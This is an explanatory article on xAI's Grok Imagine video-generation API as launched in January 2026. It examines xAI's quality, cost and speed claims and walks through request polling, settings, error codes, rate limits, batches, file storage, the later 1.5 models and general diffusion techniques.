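# The Grok Imagine API: xAI's January 2026 video generation service

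## What xAI released in January 2026

On 28 January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released the Grok Imagine API, an online service that generates and edits short videos with sound. xAI wrote its launch announcement, *Grok Imagine API* (2026), mainly for software developers and businesses that make a lot of video. In the announcement, the company claimed to lead on quality, cost and speed, and compared its model with Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora.

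An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules and protocols through which software systems communicate, according to the glossary of the *S-1/A*, a stock-market filing that SpaceX made on 1 June 2026 after buying xAI. A person who uses Grok, xAI's chatbot, types a request into an app and watches the result on a screen. A developer who uses the API writes a program that sends the request to xAI's computers in a fixed format and later collects the finished file. An online shop could use such a program to turn ten thousand product photographs into clips overnight.

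A video generator is an AI model that creates new footage from a written description (a "prompt"), a picture or an existing clip. Grok Imagine also generates the soundtrack, which can include dialogue, sound effects and music. The model behind the API is named grok-imagine-video. The label "January model" here distinguishes it from the successor xAI released in June 2026.

The launch claims cover different kinds of tasks, including text-to-video and image-to-video. In text-to-video, the model works only from a prompt. If a developer asks for a fox crossing a frozen lake at dawn, the model fills in everything the prompt leaves open, from the fox's markings to the camera movement. In image-to-video, the developer supplies a still picture that determines how the scene looks, and the model adds motion and sound.

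To edit a video, the developer supplies existing footage and an instruction, such as removing a car from the background, which the model has to carry out without changing anything else. xAI's examples included swapping a prop, turning sunshine into winter, recolouring a product and bringing a line drawing to life. An edited clip keeps the length of the original, according to TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products. For newly generated clips, developers could choose a length from 1 to 15 seconds and a resolution of 480p or 720p.

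xAI offered the API both directly and through partner platforms. It published recommendations from Fal, ComfyUI, Invideo, Flora and HeyGen, whose own products give people access to AI video tools. The recommendations praise the model but contain no measurements, and they come from businesses with an interest in its success, so they provide little evidence of its quality.

### Grok Imagine before the API

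xAI added video generation and a rebuilt image generator to its API in January 2026, according to the *Release Notes* in its developer documentation, now published under the provider's later name, SpaceXSI. The same log dates the API's public beta to November 2024 and its first image model to March 2025. Cyber Daily's *xAI adds new image generation capabilities in API* (2025) described that first image service as a single model that made up to ten images per prompt, at seven US cents each, with no control over quality, size or style.

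Grok Imagine began as a consumer product. On 2 August 2025, Musk invited people to update the X app and join a waitlist, as LatestLY's *Grok Imagine* reported. Three days later, Cyber Daily's *Grok’s new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025) described a rollout on iOS to subscribers to X's Premium+ or xAI's SuperGrok. By 8 August it was available on X, in the Grok mobile app and on the web, according to ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, ‘Spicy’ Mode* (2025). The August dates come from these press reports, but xAI (2026) confirmed the year when it listed Grok Imagine among its 2025 work in its 6 January 2026 announcement of a $20 billion funding round.

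The August version could do less than the later API. Its video tool worked only from images, which users took from their own galleries or generated with Grok, and it added ambient sound and background music. Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* noted that Google's Veo 3 could make video from text alone. Tom's Guide and Cyber Daily both gave the clip length as 15 seconds, but this is doubtful because Musk's demonstration clip ran for six seconds, and half a year later xAI was presenting 10-second videos in its apps as an advance.

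Most of the early attention went to a "spicy" setting for sexual content. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported alarm about it in the first week. By the time the API opened, sexualised images of real people made with Grok had become an international scandal.

The January release opened video generation to other companies' programs. Previously, people had used it through xAI's and X's own products. xAI also now based its claim to be the best on text-to-video, which the first consumer version had lacked.

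### The launch claims

xAI gave its announcement the subtitle "State-of-the-art video generation across quality, cost, and latency". Latency here means the time from sending a request to having the finished video.

xAI claimed first place for quality in a text-to-video ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For the ranking, people see two clips that different models made from the same prompt and choose one without knowing which model made which. xAI published a table of five standings as of the start of 28 January: Grok Imagine was first, Veo 3.1 Fast fourth, Veo 3 fifth, Sora 2 Pro ninth and Sora 2 twelfth. In the accompanying text, xAI made the weaker claim that the output was "on par with today's top providers".

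xAI also plotted scores from LMArena, a second site that ranks models by people's votes. Those scores date from 4 February, a week after the launch, so the company must have revised the announcement after first publishing it. Anyone who quotes the page as the launch-day record should allow for that.

xAI made its case on value, using charts that plotted each model's ranking score against its price per second of video. The best position combined a high score with a low price, so a model could do well without being the cheapest on the market. xAI said this reasoning came from early partners, whose message was that "quality alone is not enough if latency and cost make iteration painful". That is a fair description of how people work with these tools, since hardly anyone keeps the first attempt. The price of a usable clip is the total price of all the attempts that led to it, and the same is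 true of the waiting time.

xAI presented its latency claim in the same form, plotting ranking score against waiting time. It measured the waiting times itself, but outsiders produced the quality scores. TechSpot's early February description of the evidence for the whole launch as "internal benchmarks" was therefore too broad.

For editing, xAI compared Grok Imagine with different rivals. Human raters who viewed edited clips side by side preferred Grok Imagine to Kling o1, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, by 57% to 43%, and to Aleph, from the American company Runway, by 64.1% to 35.9%. The comparison did not include Google's Veo or OpenAI's Sora, so it does not show that xAI had beaten Google and OpenAI in every category.

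xAI used its boldest wording in a post on X rather than in the announcement. The post, which TestingCatalog reproduced with the date 29 January, called the service "the world's fastest, and most powerful video API". This goes well beyond the charts. A company can show a good balance of speed and quality by doing well against a reasonable selection of competitors, but "world's fastest" is false if any other video API is faster. There is reason to doubt that claim, because *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited Artificial Analysis timings in which two rivals were faster.

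### Why Veo and Sora

Veo is Google's family of video generation models. Sora is OpenAI's video generator, and its second version came in standard and Pro forms.

xAI did not explain why it picked these two for its table, but the likely reasons are not hard to find. They were the names that readers knew. Cyber Daily had set Grok Imagine against both in the week it appeared, long before there was an API to compare. Google and OpenAI also sold video generation through APIs of their own, so a developer could realistically drop one and take up another. And they are xAI's competitors well beyond video: when SpaceX listed its main rivals in AI for investors, OpenAI and Google were both there.

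The choice also made the result look better. The table skips from first place to fourth, so readers see a clear gap between Grok Imagine and the other models and do not learn which came second or third. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported that Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo were among the models just behind it. xAI did measure some other companies' models, which it ran through Fal's platform according to its note on the timings, but it left them out of the table. For a developer choosing a supplier in January 2026, the specialist video companies were at least as relevant as the two famous names.

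### Grok Imagine 1.0 and the 1.245 billion videos

On 2 February, five days after the API launch, xAI announced Grok Imagine 1.0 on X and called it "our biggest leap yet". The upgrade gave users of Grok's own apps 10-second videos, 720p resolution and "dramatically better audio". TechSpot was less impressed by the audio, noting that lip-syncing was still a problem in xAI's own sample clips. One early user, Oliver Campbell of the games company Capcom, found that a scene mixing a cartoon character with realistic footage held up at high speed but became "very messy at 10 seconds". Others got around the 10-second limit by joining clips. Dogan Ural, xAI's creative ambassador, made a 50-second film about an android this way.

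Press reports often treat the two announcements as one, which is easy to do because they came within a week of each other and both concern Grok Imagine video at 720p. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, for example, uses the name Grok Imagine 1.0 for everything, including the API and its ranking results. But xAI did not use the number 1.0 in the API announcement or mention the API in its post introducing 1.0. Developers could already request 15-second videos through the API when app users were being offered 10 seconds, so a report that gives 10 seconds as the maximum is describing the apps. TechSpot mentioned the API as a separate, earlier release.

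According to the same post of 2 February, Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, or about 41 million a day. This was the most widely repeated number from the launch period, but it does not show how quickly developers took up the new service. The API opened on 28 January, so roughly 25 of the 30 days had passed before any outside developer could make a public API request for video. xAI did not say how many of the videos came through the API.

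Consumer use alone could account for the 1.245 billion videos. SpaceX later reported that about 89 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of 2025, which works out to about 14 videos each. Many of those people will never have used the video tool, so the average among those who did was higher, but it is still believable for an app in which people try the same idea several times. The figure therefore counts attempts, and xAI did not say how many of the clips people kept, posted or paid for.

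The company's round numbers from that month warrant some caution. In its funding announcement, xAI put the monthly users of X and the Grok apps at about 600 million, while SpaceX, which tried to avoid counting the same person twice, gave 520 million for the end of December. There is no second count to compare with the video total. In June, SpaceX still listed Grok Imagine among its consumer products, and it mentioned image generation and voice but not video when describing the Grok API for businesses.

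## How a request becomes a finished video

When a program requests a clip from Grok Imagine, the first reply contains only a job number. The program uses that number to check whether the clip is ready, then downloads the file from a temporary web address. TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok Imagine API for text to video and editing tools* described this process at the launch, and xAI's current developer guide, *Video Generation*, describes the same one.

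The API gives each request a job number because a video typically takes up to several minutes to generate, according to xAI, and many programs abandon a web request well before then. That is why Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers, advises its customers to lengthen their time limits for Grok Imagine. If a program relied on a single long connection and it dropped, the program would have no way to retrieve the clip, even if xAI's computers had almost finished it. A job number still works after a dropped connection or a program restart, as long as the developer has saved it. OpenAI's video API also uses jobs.

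### A 10-second clip from start to finish

Suppose that a developer wants ten seconds of a fox crossing a frozen lake, in widescreen at 720p. The settings below match a sample request for the January model in xAI's *Video Overview*. The program sends them to the generations endpoint, the address on xAI's servers that takes orders for new clips:

```json
{
  "model": "grok-imagine-video",
  "prompt": "A fox crosses a frozen lake at dawn",
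  "duration": 10,
  "aspect_ratio": "16:9",
  "resolution": "720p"
}
```

The `model` field specifies the generator, and `prompt` contains the description. Because the request contains no picture or footage, xAI treats it as a text-to-video job. The `duration` is in seconds, `aspect_ratio` is the ratio of the picture's width to its height, and `resolution` sets the number of pixel rows. The program also sends its API key, a secret code that identifies the customer.

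xAI answers at once, with a single field:

```json
{"request_id": "7c1e52d0-..."}
```

The program then asks for the status of that job every few seconds, which programmers call polling. Until the clip is ready, the status is `pending`. After that, the program gets a fuller reply:

```json
{
  "status": "done",
  "model": "grok-imagine-video",
  "video": {
    "url": "(temporary link to the MP4 file)",
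    "duration": 10,
    "respect_moderation": true
  }
}
```

Here `done` means that the job is finished, `model` is the generator used, and `duration` is the clip's length. Before downloading the video from the link in `url`, the program should check `respect_moderation`. If its value is `false`, xAI's content filter has withheld the clip, even though the job is `done`. Since April 2026, replies have also included the exact cost of the request, according to the SpaceXSI release notes. If xAI could not make the clip, the status is `failed` and the reply contains an error code and a message.

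Polling adds a short delay, since a program that checks every five seconds can detect a finished clip almost five seconds late. xAI polled every second when it timed the models for its launch charts.

Developers who rely on unofficial instructions can get stuck at this stage. Glama's *Video Generation and Edit*, a third-party guide from the launch period, gives the final status as `completed`. xAI reports `done` instead, so a program that waits for `completed` will keep polling after the video is ready. OpenAI's video API uses `completed`, so that error may come from confusing the two services. The same guide puts the video link at the top level of the reply, whereas xAI puts it inside `video`. *Get Video Generation Results*, from the reseller CometAPI, lists another status, `expired`, which is not in xAI's current guide. A careful developer therefore has the program stop polling on any status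 other than `pending`.

### Settings and their limits

Most of the settings date from the launch. The table compares TestingCatalog's list from that time with xAI's current guide.

| Setting | At launch | Added by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 to 15 seconds | No change |
| Aspect ratio | 16:9, 9:16, 4:3, 3:4, 3:2, 2:3, 1:1 | 21:9 and 5:2 |
| Resolution | 480p, 720p | 1080p, on the 1.5 models only |
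| Sound | Included | A switch for silent clips |

By default, the API produces an eight-second widescreen clip at 480p. Developers can request 720p, the only other resolution available at launch.

Some limits depend on the kind of job. With the January model, reference-to-video clips, which follow the look of supplied images, can last at most 10 seconds. In image-to-video, xAI ignores the `aspect_ratio` field and the clip always takes the shape of the starting picture, so a landscape photograph produces a landscape video even if the developer asks for an upright one.

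The January model never gained 1080p. In May 2026, xAI's overview still listed only 480p and 720p. According to SpaceXSI's release notes, 1080p arrived in July with grok-imagine-video-1.5. That model produces 1080p directly, while the cheaper 1.5-lite makes a 720p clip and enlarges it.

Developers can now get a silent clip by setting `generate_audio` to `false`. This option probably came after the launch, since Glama's launch-period guide does not include it, but the exact date is unclear because SpaceXSI's release notes do not mention the addition.

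### What the software kits handle

Developers can avoid writing the polling code by using a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code. xAI publishes one for the programming language Python. Its `generate()` command sends the request, checks the status and returns the finished clip, so the developer doesn't handle the job number. Vercel's AI SDK does the same for JavaScript.

The Python kit checks once a second by default, and Vercel's kit checks every five seconds. Both stop waiting after 10 minutes. Developers can change these values, and xAI's example for a 15-second clip extends the wait to 15 minutes.

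A job can still finish after a timeout, because the limit applies only to how long the kit waits, and xAI's guide does not describe any command for stopping a single job on its servers. The clip may well be ready a minute after the program stops waiting, so a developer whose program responds by ordering again could pay for two. The Python kit's separate `start()` and `get()` commands can avoid this. `start()` returns the job number, which the program can save, and `get()` checks on the job whenever the developer likes.

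The kit can also run several jobs at once. In xAI's example, a program requests five-second clips of a cat, a dog and a hummingbird at the same time, rather than waiting for each to finish before requesting the next. xAI recommends this method for comparing prompts or making variations.

### When a request fails

Some errors come back immediately, in place of a job number, as standard web server error codes, which xAI lists in *Debugging Errors*. Others appear only when the program polls and finds that the job has failed.

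| Error | When the program sees it | Usual cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | At once | Invalid setting or incorrect API key | Fix the request |
| 401 | At once | Missing or invalid authorisation | Supply a valid key |
| 403 | At once | The key or team lacks permission, or xAI has blocked it | Ask the team's administrator |
| 404 | At once | Unknown model or mistyped address | Correct the name |
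| 405 | At once | Wrong type of request for that address | Change the type |
| 415 | At once | Empty request or missing format label | Complete the request |
| 422 | At once | A field in the wrong format | Correct the field |
| 429 | At once | Too many requests | Wait, then retry |
| `invalid_argument` | By polling | Unsupported duration, bad input file, overlong prompt, conflicting modes or blocked content | Change the request |
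| `permission_denied` | By polling | No access to that video operation | Check the key and the team's access |
| `failed_precondition` | By polling | The chosen model cannot do what the request asks | Change the model or settings |
| `service_unavailable` | By polling | Temporary overload | Retry later |
| `internal_error` | By polling | A fault at xAI | Retry, then contact support with the job number |

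Of these errors, only 429, `service_unavailable` and `internal_error` justify sending the same request again. The others point to a problem with the request, the key or the customer's permissions, and repeating the request unchanged will normally produce the same error. A program that retries after every failure will waste its request allowance on jobs that cannot succeed.

A request can receive a job number even if its settings are invalid. xAI lists invalid arguments under error 400, which is returned immediately, but its example of a failed job is a request with an empty prompt, where the error appears only when the program polls for the result. The guide also lists an unsupported duration among the errors that polling can reveal. Developers therefore have to handle invalid settings both when submitting a request and when polling, and it helps to check the obvious limits before submitting.

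The `invalid_argument` error code covers both ordinary mistakes and content that xAI's moderation has blocked. A developer cannot tell from the code alone whether to shorten the clip or rewrite the prompt, so the program should also record the accompanying message.

### Rate limits

xAI limits how often each customer can send requests. Under xAI's *Rate Limits*, a new customer can send 10 video requests per second, and one who has spent $5,000 since the start of 2026 can send 158. xAI calculates the per-second figure by dividing a per-minute budget by 48, so the new customer's limit corresponds to roughly 480 requests a minute. An earlier version of the model's own page, xAI's *grok-imagine-video*, allowed 70 a minute. The documentation switched to per-second figures on 24 June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (June 24, 2026)* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes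 to developer documentation.

If the online shop used a simple program to send requests for its ten thousand photographs as fast as possible, it would exceed the limit of 10 per second almost immediately. xAI would reject the excess requests with error 429 instead of queuing them, so those products would have no job number to poll. If the program ignored the errors, most of the videos would not be made.

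xAI's recommended remedy is exponential backoff, in which the program waits longer after each refusal. Its sample code, written for text models, waits one second, then two, four and eight, and gives up if the fifth attempt also fails. Pacing the requests from the start works better for a job of this size. At 480 a minute, the shop could submit all ten thousand in about 21 minutes. Under the earlier limit of 70 a minute, it would have needed nearly two and a half hours.

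xAI does not specify in *Rate Limits* whether status checks count towards the limit. If they do, a new customer who polls 50 jobs once a second would be sending five times the permitted number of requests before ordering anything new. Checking each job less often costs little, since the clips take a while to make in any case.

The documentation is also unclear about how a customer gets a higher limit. In xAI's table, the video limits rise with spending, but according to a note on the same page, the spending tiers apply only to text, embedding and voice models, and video customers should contact the sales department. Customers can look up their actual limit in xAI's online console.

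### Batches

A batch suits the shop better than thousands of separate requests. xAI released its Batch API in January 2026 and extended it to video in March. According to xAI's *Batch API*, the developer creates a batch, adds requests to it, checks its progress and collects the results. xAI processes the requests in the background, and they do not count towards the rate limits. Most finish within 24 hours, although xAI does not guarantee this.

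A developer can also upload the whole batch as one file, with one request per line. Each line includes an identifier the developer chooses, such as a product number, for matching the finished clip to its photograph. One file can hold up to 50,000 requests and 200 megabytes, so the shop's ten thousand requests would fit. The photographs themselves would fit only if they averaged less than 20 kilobytes each, so the shop should put links to them in the file instead. It should also test the file carefully, because xAI cancels the entire batch if any line is invalid.

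Each result becomes available when its request finishes, so developers can collect the first clip before the last one is done. The links to the videos expire after one hour, so xAI tells developers to download the files promptly after retrieving the results.

### Keeping and reusing files

Links from ordinary requests are temporary too. xAI's *Files API Integration* describes them as good only for fetching a file shortly after generation, but gives no exact lifetime. In the first months of the service, a customer who wanted to keep a clip had to download it before its link expired.

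In June 2026, xAI began letting customers save finished videos in their own storage on its servers. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Developers* (2026), the option entered the technical reference on 11 June. To use it, the developer includes a `storage_options` field with a file name in the original request. The finished reply then includes a permanent file number as well as the usual temporary link. According to xAI's *Persisting Generated Output*, the file can stay in storage indefinitely or expire after one hour to 30 days. xAI checks the storage settings before it starts generating, so a mistake in them does not use up a job.

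Developers can also use a stored file as input to another request. According to xAI's *Referencing Files as Input*, the developer gives the file number instead of a web link, and the file can remain private. xAI accepts PNG, JPEG and WebP pictures and MP4 videos. In one of its examples, a program generates a picture of a city, adds neon signs and then animates the result, without downloading anything between steps.

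Customers can also ask for a public link, which anyone can open until the customer revokes it or it expires. Each team can have 1,000 active public links at a time. If the shop asked for a link with every clip, xAI would store all ten thousand videos but create links for only the first thousand. The remaining replies would have the status `done` and contain a file number, but with a `public_url_error` instead of a link. The shop would not need to generate those videos again, but it would have to publish them from its own website.

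## What the model can generate and what is known of its design

At launch, developers could use Grok Imagine to generate a new clip from a text prompt or a still image. By November 2026, the API also accepted reference images, preset voices, clips to continue, and images to show at exact moments in the video. xAI had split these functions across three models, none of which supported all of them.

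### From the January model to 1.5-lite

The January model gained functions after its release, and by 6 May xAI also listed reference-to-video and extension, which continues an existing clip. Extension had reached Grok's own apps on 2 March, according to *Grok Can Now Extend AI Videos*, a post on the blog of the retailer BASENOR.

The successor, grok-imagine-video-1.5, started with fewer functions. The version xAI previewed on 3 June could only animate still images, at up to 720p, according to xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026). It was still an image-to-video model when it left preview on 16 June. In *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), xAI claimed fewer warps, more believable weight and momentum, and clearer, better-synchronised speech, but gave figures only for speed. Users of Grok's apps got a variant called Video 1.5 Fast.

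On 31 July, xAI added text-to-video, reference pictures and native 1080p to version 1.5, according to its announcement, *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026). By the next day, it had rewritten its documentation to focus on version 1.5 instead of the January model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). A request could then include up to seven reference pictures, and xAI later raised the limit to 14.

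The release date of the cheaper 1.5-lite is unclear. xAI's *Image & Video Overview* marked it as new on 13 November, but SpaceXSI's release notes don't list it.

The table shows what each model offered in mid-November 2026.

| | January model | 1.5 | 1.5-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | 720p | 1080p | 1080p, enlarged from 720p |
| Image-to-video | 720p | 1080p | 1080p, enlarged from 720p |
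| Reference-to-video | 720p, 7 pictures, 10 seconds | 720p, 14 pictures, 15 seconds | No |
| Pinned last and middle frames | No | 720p | No |
| Extension | 720p | No | No |
| Speech | Dialogue, with no promise of lip-sync | Lip-synced, with optional preset voices | Lip-synced |

A developer who moves everything to 1.5 therefore loses extension, and editing as well, since xAI offers both only on the January model.

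### Starting from words or from a picture

According to xAI's *Image-to-Video*, a prompt is required for text-to-video but optional for image-to-video. The supplied picture becomes the first frame, and the model has to keep its contents recognisable while it generates the movement. xAI said that version 1.5 keeps the source picture's detail and lighting and continues the picture "rather than reinterpreting it".

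That suits an online shop, whose customers should see the same shoe in the clip as in the catalogue. But a photograph shows only one side of the shoe, so if the prompt describes a camera circling it, the model has to generate a heel that may not match the real product.

For text-to-video on 1.5 and 1.5-lite, xAI explains that an image generator first makes a still from the prompt and the video model then animates it. The customer sends a single request and never receives the still. xAI announced on 31 July that text-to-video "pairs our image generation with image-to-video", and it added the fuller explanation to its documentation on 6 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026).

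xAI does not discuss the consequences, but some follow from the order of the steps. Take the prompt about a fox crossing a frozen lake. The image generator has to settle the composition before anything moves, including where the fox stands and how far away the camera is. If the still shows a fox with five legs, the animation starts from that mistake, and a video model that is good at preserving its source picture may preserve the extra leg too. Prompts in which something appears late are awkward for the same reason. A developer who wants the fox to run into an empty landscape could easily get a first frame with the fox already in it.

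Developers who want to approve the composition can carry out the two steps themselves. They can generate up to ten images in one request to xAI's image generator, choose the best, correct it with an image edit and submit it as an image-to-video job. An image costs a few cents, so rejecting one is much cheaper than rejecting a finished clip.

Knowing that the image is generated first and then animated also helps to diagnose a faulty clip. An error visible in the first frame came from the image generator, and rewording the scene description may fix it. If a fox looks right at first but merges with the ice three seconds later, the error came from the animation.

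xAI documents this process only for the two 1.5 models. It has not said whether the January model also makes a still first or goes straight from prompt to video, so developers should not assume that the two generations fail in the same way. It also means that a text-to-video score for 1.5 is partly a score for xAI's image generator.

### Reference pictures and voices

Suppose the shop wants a woman to walk into a room carrying one of its handbags. The catalogue photograph would make a poor first frame because the clip would have to open on a bag against a white background. Used as a reference picture, the photograph determines what the bag looks like and leaves the rest of the scene open. xAI's *Reference-to-Video* recommends using reference pictures for virtual try-ons, product placement and stories with recurring characters.

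In the prompt, the developer refers to each picture by a numbered tag, for example to say that the person in one picture wears the shirt in another. The numbers now start at zero, but they started at one in xAI's sample from May, so tags in old prompts may refer to the wrong pictures. If the developer also sets the opening frame, that frame becomes number zero and the other pictures' numbers go up by one.

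xAI's most crowded example uses 14 pictures: a woman, a room and twelve pieces of furniture and decoration. In the resulting 15-second clip, the woman welcomes viewers to her dream living room. Another example uses portraits of two people and a photograph of a café to produce a short argument between them, with a cut from a wide shot to a view over one speaker's shoulder.

xAI chose these clips, so they show what the model can do and leave open how often it succeeds. The company's advice is more revealing about the weak points. When there are many references, xAI recommends giving each one a single role and a fixed place in the scene, keeping the cast small and keeping props still. Presumably the model is otherwise prone to mixing up objects or faces, or to changing a prop as it moves.

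With 1.5, a developer can also give up to three speakers preset voices from xAI's text-to-speech list. The voices work with or without reference pictures. If a voice name is invalid, the API returns error 400 and a list of the valid names. Only trusted partners can supply their own recordings, and they must ask xAI for access.

Reference-to-video stops at 720p even on 1.5, so a shop that wants 1080p cannot use references or preset voices in the same request.

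### Fixing frames at exact moments

Developers can pin an image as a frame of the clip at a moment they choose, whereas a reference picture only influences what appears. They have always been able to pin the first frame, which is how image-to-video works, and with version 1.5 they can also pin the last frame and up to four in between.

If the developer supplies a first and a last frame, the model generates the movement between them. If the developer supplies only a last frame, the model generates an opening that leads to it. Using the same picture for both frames produces a loop. In all these cases, the developer can add an optional prompt to direct the motion and camera work.

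xAI demonstrates middle frames, which it calls keyframes, with a 12-second film of an oak tree over a year. The clip begins and ends on the same picture of the tree in spring, and passes through summer, autumn and winter pictures at three, six and nine seconds. The model generates the ripening wheat, the harvest, the snow and the thaw.

A 15-second clip can contain up to six pinned pictures. If they are evenly spaced, the model has to fill three-second gaps between them. xAI rounds the time of each keyframe to the nearest third of a second, which can move it by up to a sixth of a second. That is accurate enough for a change of season but could be too coarse for matching a cut to a drumbeat. xAI rejects a request if two keyframes round to the same time.

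xAI says pins work best when they show the same scene. It advises generating one still and editing it to make the others, so that only the intended details differ. If the pictures showed the scene from different angles, the model would also have to bridge the change of viewpoint, and the result could be a strange morph instead of one smooth shot.

Version 1.5 can produce 1080p video from a single starting picture. If the developer adds a last frame, a keyframe or a reference, xAI treats the job as reference-to-video instead of image-to-video, and the limit drops to 720p. The January model does not accept last frames or keyframes, and it cannot combine a starting picture with references.

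### Making longer scenes

A developer can get past the 15-second limit by extending a finished clip, as xAI's *Video Extension* explains. The developer supplies 2 to 15 seconds of footage and a prompt for what happens next. The model adds 2 to 10 seconds, six by default, and returns the old and new footage as one file. The result keeps the original's aspect ratio and its resolution, up to 720p.

Adding a 10-second extension to a 15-second source makes a 25-second video, which is too long to use as a source again. To continue, the developer would have to separate the last 15 seconds, extend that clip and join the result to the first 10 seconds.

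Because 1.5 cannot extend clips, xAI's sample program generates a five-second clip with 1.5, then uses the older January model to extend it by six seconds. The extension therefore lacks the better motion and speech that xAI claims for 1.5.

In *Why Video Agent models are next*, a June 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, former xAI engineer Ethan He, who worked on video extension there, explained the problem it was meant to solve. Creators used to make longer videos by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. This sometimes works, he said, but the picture gets worse after a few rounds. A character's voice may also change, since a single frame contains no sound. As he remembered it, Google's Veo 3 carried over about one second of footage, which was slightly better but still lost quality with repeated use.

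According to Ethan He, when Grok Imagine extends a video, it has access to all of the earlier generated footage, including who has spoken and which objects have appeared. In its documentation, xAI says only that the new part continues from the last frame. Both can be true, because the model can start at the last frame and still use the earlier footage. Through the API, however, it can receive at most 15 seconds of that footage.

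xAI does not give a reason for that limit, but the amount of data is a plausible one. In Cosmos, a video model that Ethan He had worked on at the chipmaker Nvidia, five seconds of footage took up 50,000 to 60,000 tokens, the units of data that such a model processes. At that rate, 15 seconds would need up to 180,000 tokens, and 50 seconds would need at least half a million.

Reference images reduce the amount of earlier footage the model has to process. If a character leaves in the first scene and returns in the last, the model needs only a picture of the character, not the footage in between. Ethan He, who also helped build reference-to-video, called this approach "an intermediate solution". He would like a model to look back through the earlier footage and find the right moment.

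xAI suggested another method when it previewed 1.5: prepare a separate opening picture for every shot, animate each one and join the results. Since every shot starts from a clean picture, damage does not build up from one to the next. The shots have no shared memory of the sound, however, so a character could speak in a different voice in each. The preset voices that xAI added in the summer reduce that problem.

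In the apps, a trial product called Grok Imagine Agent joins clips for the user. A language model plans the film and calls other tools to make and combine the clips. The Latent Space hosts tried it during the interview, hoping for a minute of video, and got 36 seconds.

### What xAI has disclosed about the design

xAI has published no architecture, training data or training method for its video models. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* pointed out the lack of information soon after the launch, and xAI has added little since. Besides the still-image step in text-to-video, the main detail is that 1.5 generates sound effects, background noise and dialogue "in the same pass". On training, xAI says that it does not use the media that API customers generate. That rules out one source of footage without identifying any that it did use.

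Ethan He, who joined xAI in mid-2025, has given the fullest account from inside the project. By his account, xAI then had "no infra, no data, and no model" for video, and a few engineers built Grok Imagine 0.9, which generated pictures and sound together, in three months. He called this Grok Imagine's first model, but Grok's app was already animating pictures in early August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with that timetable. He may have meant the first model the new team built from scratch.

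Ethan He said that he was one of several engineers on the first model, then worked on references and extension, and finally led a small team researching long, interactive video that responds in real time. The podcast introduced him as "the guy who led it", which implies a broader role than he describes and could lead readers to take his opinions for xAI's official account of the system.

He attributed the speed of the work to a close team with few meetings and to xAI's existing computing systems, which allowed many experiments a day. He said much of the improvement came from finding small bugs in the data and training code, and less from new algorithms. When the hosts asked how xAI had trained its generators, he declined to give specifics. He described the process as "quite standard" and used Cosmos for his examples.

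### How video generators with sound usually work

Video generators usually use diffusion, which trains a network to turn random noise into video. xAI has not confirmed that Grok Imagine works this way.

Developers first need videos with accurate descriptions. Online video titles are of little use, since a video of mountains may have a title about the uploader's mood. Developers therefore pay people to write captions, and later use AI models to write them. Ethan He told Latent Space that the instruction for Cosmos was to describe each video so fully that a blind person could reconstruct it in their head.

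The next step is compression. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million pixels, too many for the main network to handle one at a time. A smaller network, called an autoencoder, converts each patch of the picture into a short list of numbers and can convert it back. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the million pixels become about 3,900 patches. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so many autoencoders compress several frames together. Merging four frames into one cuts the data by another factor of four.

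The main network learns from this compressed video. In a common form of diffusion called flow matching, developers mix each training example with random noise:

noisy video = (1 − *t*) × clean video + *t* × noise

The video is clean at *t* = 0 and pure noise at *t* = 1. The network learns which way to change a noisy version to bring it closer to the clean one. To make a new clip, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network in small steps from *t* = 1 to *t* = 0, with the prompt guiding each step. The autoencoder then converts the result into ordinary video.

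Developers usually train an image generator before the video generator, because learning how words relate to appearances takes less computation with a billion pictures than with a billion videos. *STIV* (2025), which describes a video generator that can work from text and a starting image, trained a text-to-image model first and copied its weights, the numbers it had learned, into the video model. It left out the part that relates one frame to another, which the video model had to learn from footage. It also removed the prompt from a random tenth of the training examples, a standard technique that teaches the network to generate with and without instructions.

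Version 1.5 goes through its image stage every time a customer requests text-to-video. STIV's image stage was part of training, before the video model existed, and does not mean that the finished model makes a still for every prompt.

Developers can generate sound along with video by compressing the audio as well and training the network to clean up both together. Timing is difficult because a footstep has to sound when the foot lands, while a caption can describe a video loosely. Music is also hard, according to Ethan He, because the AI models that write captions are bad at describing beat and tone. xAI's statement that 1.5 makes sound in the same pass would fit this design but does not specify the method.

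Early diffusion models needed a hundred steps or more to generate one clip. Developers now shorten the process through distillation, training a second model to match the first one's results in far fewer steps. Versions of Cosmos needed only four or eight steps. Ethan He came closest to describing xAI's own method when discussing why Grok's image generation was so fast. He mentioned distillation and the work of the engineers who run xAI's models.

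Many services also rewrite the customer's prompt. A diffusion model follows prompts literally, so "a cat" may produce a motionless cat on a white background. Cosmos first used a language model larger than its video model to expand short prompts into detailed descriptions. Ethan He believes that most recent progress in video generation has come from better language models, and he left xAI partly to work on them. Whether or not Grok Imagine rewrites prompts, describing the background, movement and camera has little downside for a developer.

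### The Aurora attribution

Some companies that resell access to Grok Imagine describe its design more specifically. According to ImagineArt's *Grok Video*, the model uses an "Aurora autoregressive architecture", which supposedly predicts frames one at a time instead of using diffusion. Segmind's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Reference to Video* describes version 1.5 as "built on xAI's Aurora engine". Aurora is an image model that xAI released in 2024.

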